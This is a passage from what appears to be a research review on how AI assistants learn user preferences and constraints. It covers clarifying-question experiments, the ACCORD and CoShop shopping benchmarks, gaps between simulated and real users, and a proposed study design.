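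Comparing answers within the group that had been asked questions gives clearer evidence. These participants accepted 60 per cent of the answers when the violation was in a part the questions had covered, and 43 per cent when it was in the other part. They named the violation in 23 per cent of cases when it was in a covered part and 37 per cent when it was in the other part. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it. But the paragraphs on the topics they had discussed also followed their own choices, while the assistant picked the preference for the other part at random. People may have looked more closely at a paragraph that did not suit them, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

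People can also notice a violation and accept it. Participants left the paragraph unchanged in 24 per cent of the cases where they later said they had noticed the problem. They said this after the researchers had explained the violations, so some may have overestimated how much they had noticed.

The researchers prepared the answers in advance, and in both groups two thirds of them contained a violation. The experiment therefore can't show whether asking questions makes a real assistant break fewer limits. At the acceptance rates above, an assistant that asks questions would have to give a quarter fewer violating answers for people to accept the same number of them as without questions. The choices of lock and apartment were also hypothetical, and the bonus for responding carefully was 20 pence. People may check more thoroughly when their own money is involved.

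Still, the results point to a risk for systems that learn limits from what people accept. If QuAcq treated acceptance in this experiment as a "yes", it would delete the violated constraint from its candidates about half the time after clarifying questions, and almost 40% of the time without them.

### Preferences that appear during a task

People cannot report some preferences at the start because they do not have them yet. The benchmark *ACCORD* (2026) tests whether agents can handle such changes in preference, using 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. A language model plays the user and follows rules about when to reveal each preference. The table gives average satisfaction scores, from 0 to 1, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five agents tested, on the tasks it completed.

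| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | A shoe size that the user gives only when asked | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A feature that the user would give up if necessary | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible | A colour that is out of stock, with an acceptable second choice | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | Carbon-fibre plates, which the user wants only after the agent mentions them | 0.23 | 0.65 |

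Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because the agent gets some credit even when it fails to meet them. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in shopping, because an agent cannot find them by asking what the user wants and has to describe something the user hasn't considered. Claude met every preference in 26 per cent of shopping tasks and 21 per cent of travel tasks. Prompting it to decide before each step whether it was uncertain about the user's preferences hardly changed its overall scores.

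The result for triggered preferences in shopping rests on only about 35 preferences. The simulated users should also have revealed a preference whenever the agent mentioned the relevant feature, but they did so in only 78 per cent of checks in shopping and 75 per cent in travel. These mistakes cannot explain most of the failures in shopping, but they may explain many of those in travel. Newer models may do better.

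### Shoppers who need examples or explanations

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses three categories from economics to describe what a person needs before they can have a preference. A shopper can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. For an "experience" feature, such as a neckline, they may need to see examples. For a "credence" feature, such as the difference between two fabrics, they may need an explanation.

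In one study, 25 people imagined buying a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference in 85 per cent of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75 per cent of those where they had asked for an explanation. The features they needed help with varied from person to person.

This supports showing examples before insisting on an answer, but the evidence is limited. The researchers counted any written preference as a success and did not check whether it lasted or led to a better purchase. They also had no comparison group that simply heard the question again.

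The CoShop benchmark applies the idea to 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. The target is an item that a real customer bought or rated highly. The agent has up to five turns of conversation and then recommends five items. The shopper chooses one using only the features they have learned to care about, so they may not choose the target even when the agent recommends it.

| Agent | Clothes | Films | Books |
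|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |

Claude found the right item 94 per cent of the time when it had all the preferences at the start, so searching was not the main difficulty. GPT-5.2 averaged 57 per cent when shoppers could answer every question directly, and 28 per cent when they sometimes needed examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 ended 37 per cent of its conversations after two turns. The agents typically gave no technical explanations, although their instructions summarised the three categories. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the agent's descriptions of its examples with complete ones, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

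CoShop's method of assigning features to categories is questionable. It relies on how often a customer bought items with a feature, and treats rare values as credence features. As a result, all 100 book buyers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author. Real readers often start with an author they like, so the scores for books may be a poor guide to how agents would serve them.

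CoShop and ACCORD also take a middle position on constructed preferences. Their users discover preferences during the conversation, but the researchers fixed those preferences in advance. An agent can fail to bring out the user's wish for carbon-fibre plates, but it cannot talk the user into a new wish. The benchmarks therefore test how well agents help people discover preferences, but not the risk that agents shape them.

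### Do simulated users behave like people?

The simulated users in most earlier sections had a utility function the researchers wrote, so they could not have shown that people construct their preferences. Language models can imitate people more freely, but they tend to be too easy to work with. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 simulators played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. About 29 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent of the GPT-4o simulator's, and that simulator was three times as likely to be polite. Simulators also gave more details at once and complained less.

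The automatic scoring was also unreliable. People considered the agent successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures.

Simulated users can understate an agent's success rate with real people as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran 18 retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With American participants, the agent succeeded 31 per cent of the time on tasks it had never completed with simulated users, and 39 per cent of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60 per cent. Part of the first gap may come from how the researchers chose the tasks, since a task that fails in five simulated runs may succeed in a sixth. Changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

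The errors also differed between groups. The agent succeeded 51 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulators' predictions were worse for the second group.

CoShop and ACCORD avoid one of these faults by controlling when their users reveal information. But CoShop's shoppers never forget a preference or change their minds, and they ask for more detail when a real customer might leave. In both studies of simulators, the people played roles with goals the researchers gave them, so neither study shows how people behave when working out their own preferences.

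### Which remedies address which errors?

When people's mistakes are random, a noise model such as Bradley–Terry works well, and asking again helps too. If someone gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time and their answers are independent, the majority of three answers is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of five 90 per cent. But if the wording pushes people towards option A, asking again in the same words only makes the system more confident in A. Wu suggests asking people how sure they are, checking their choices for consistency, and having them state their criteria before they choose, but the experiments did not test these remedies.

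Asking people for reasons, as the Critiquing Preference Perceptron does, can reveal a feature that the system lacks. But people can also sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice, as they did with the stockings. A system could test a reason by showing two options that differ only in the feature the person named. If someone says they chose a flat for its balcony, the system could offer the same flat with and without one, at slightly different rents.

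All of these remedies take extra questions, and people's patience is limited. CoShop allows 20 clarifying questions, based on earlier estimates of how many questions people will tolerate before they give up. That is far fewer than SetMargin needed to configure a computer. There is little evidence on how accuracy changes as people tire. Zheng and colleagues found that accounting for the order of the scenarios did not change their results, but half of their participants finished within 17 minutes, so many may not have tired.

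Stated limits need a different remedy. People in the clarifying-question experiment knew they wanted the lock within a week, but they accepted answers that broke a requirement shown on their screen. A program could compare a two-week delivery time with a one-week limit and reject the answer before anyone saw it. Zheng and colleagues propose extra checks of this kind on the topics the assistant has asked about, as well as prompts that send people back to their requirements, but they tested neither. They cite earlier work in which making people deliberate reduced their reliance on bad advice, although people liked those systems less.

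### A study that could decide between the pictures

Researchers could ask people about the same real products, randomly assigning them to choose between pairs, give ratings, or see examples before answering. Two weeks later, everyone would answer again, half by the same method and half by another. They would then choose a product to keep, and later say whether they wanted to exchange it.

If people make mistakes in 10 per cent of their answers, two answers to the same question should disagree 18 per cent of the time. If preferences are fixed, changing the method should leave this figure about the same, and the groups' average weights should converge as they answer more questions. If people construct their preferences, changing the method should cause more disagreement than repeating the question does, and the groups' average weights should remain different however many questions they answer.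 Under the benchmarks' middle position, the groups should differ at first and converge once everybody has seen the same examples and explanations.

The study should also ask for limits, such as a maximum price, and later offer real products slightly beyond them. People may keep the same limits under every method while their preferences shift. If so, a system could ask about the limits once and ask about preferences again whenever the person has seen something new.
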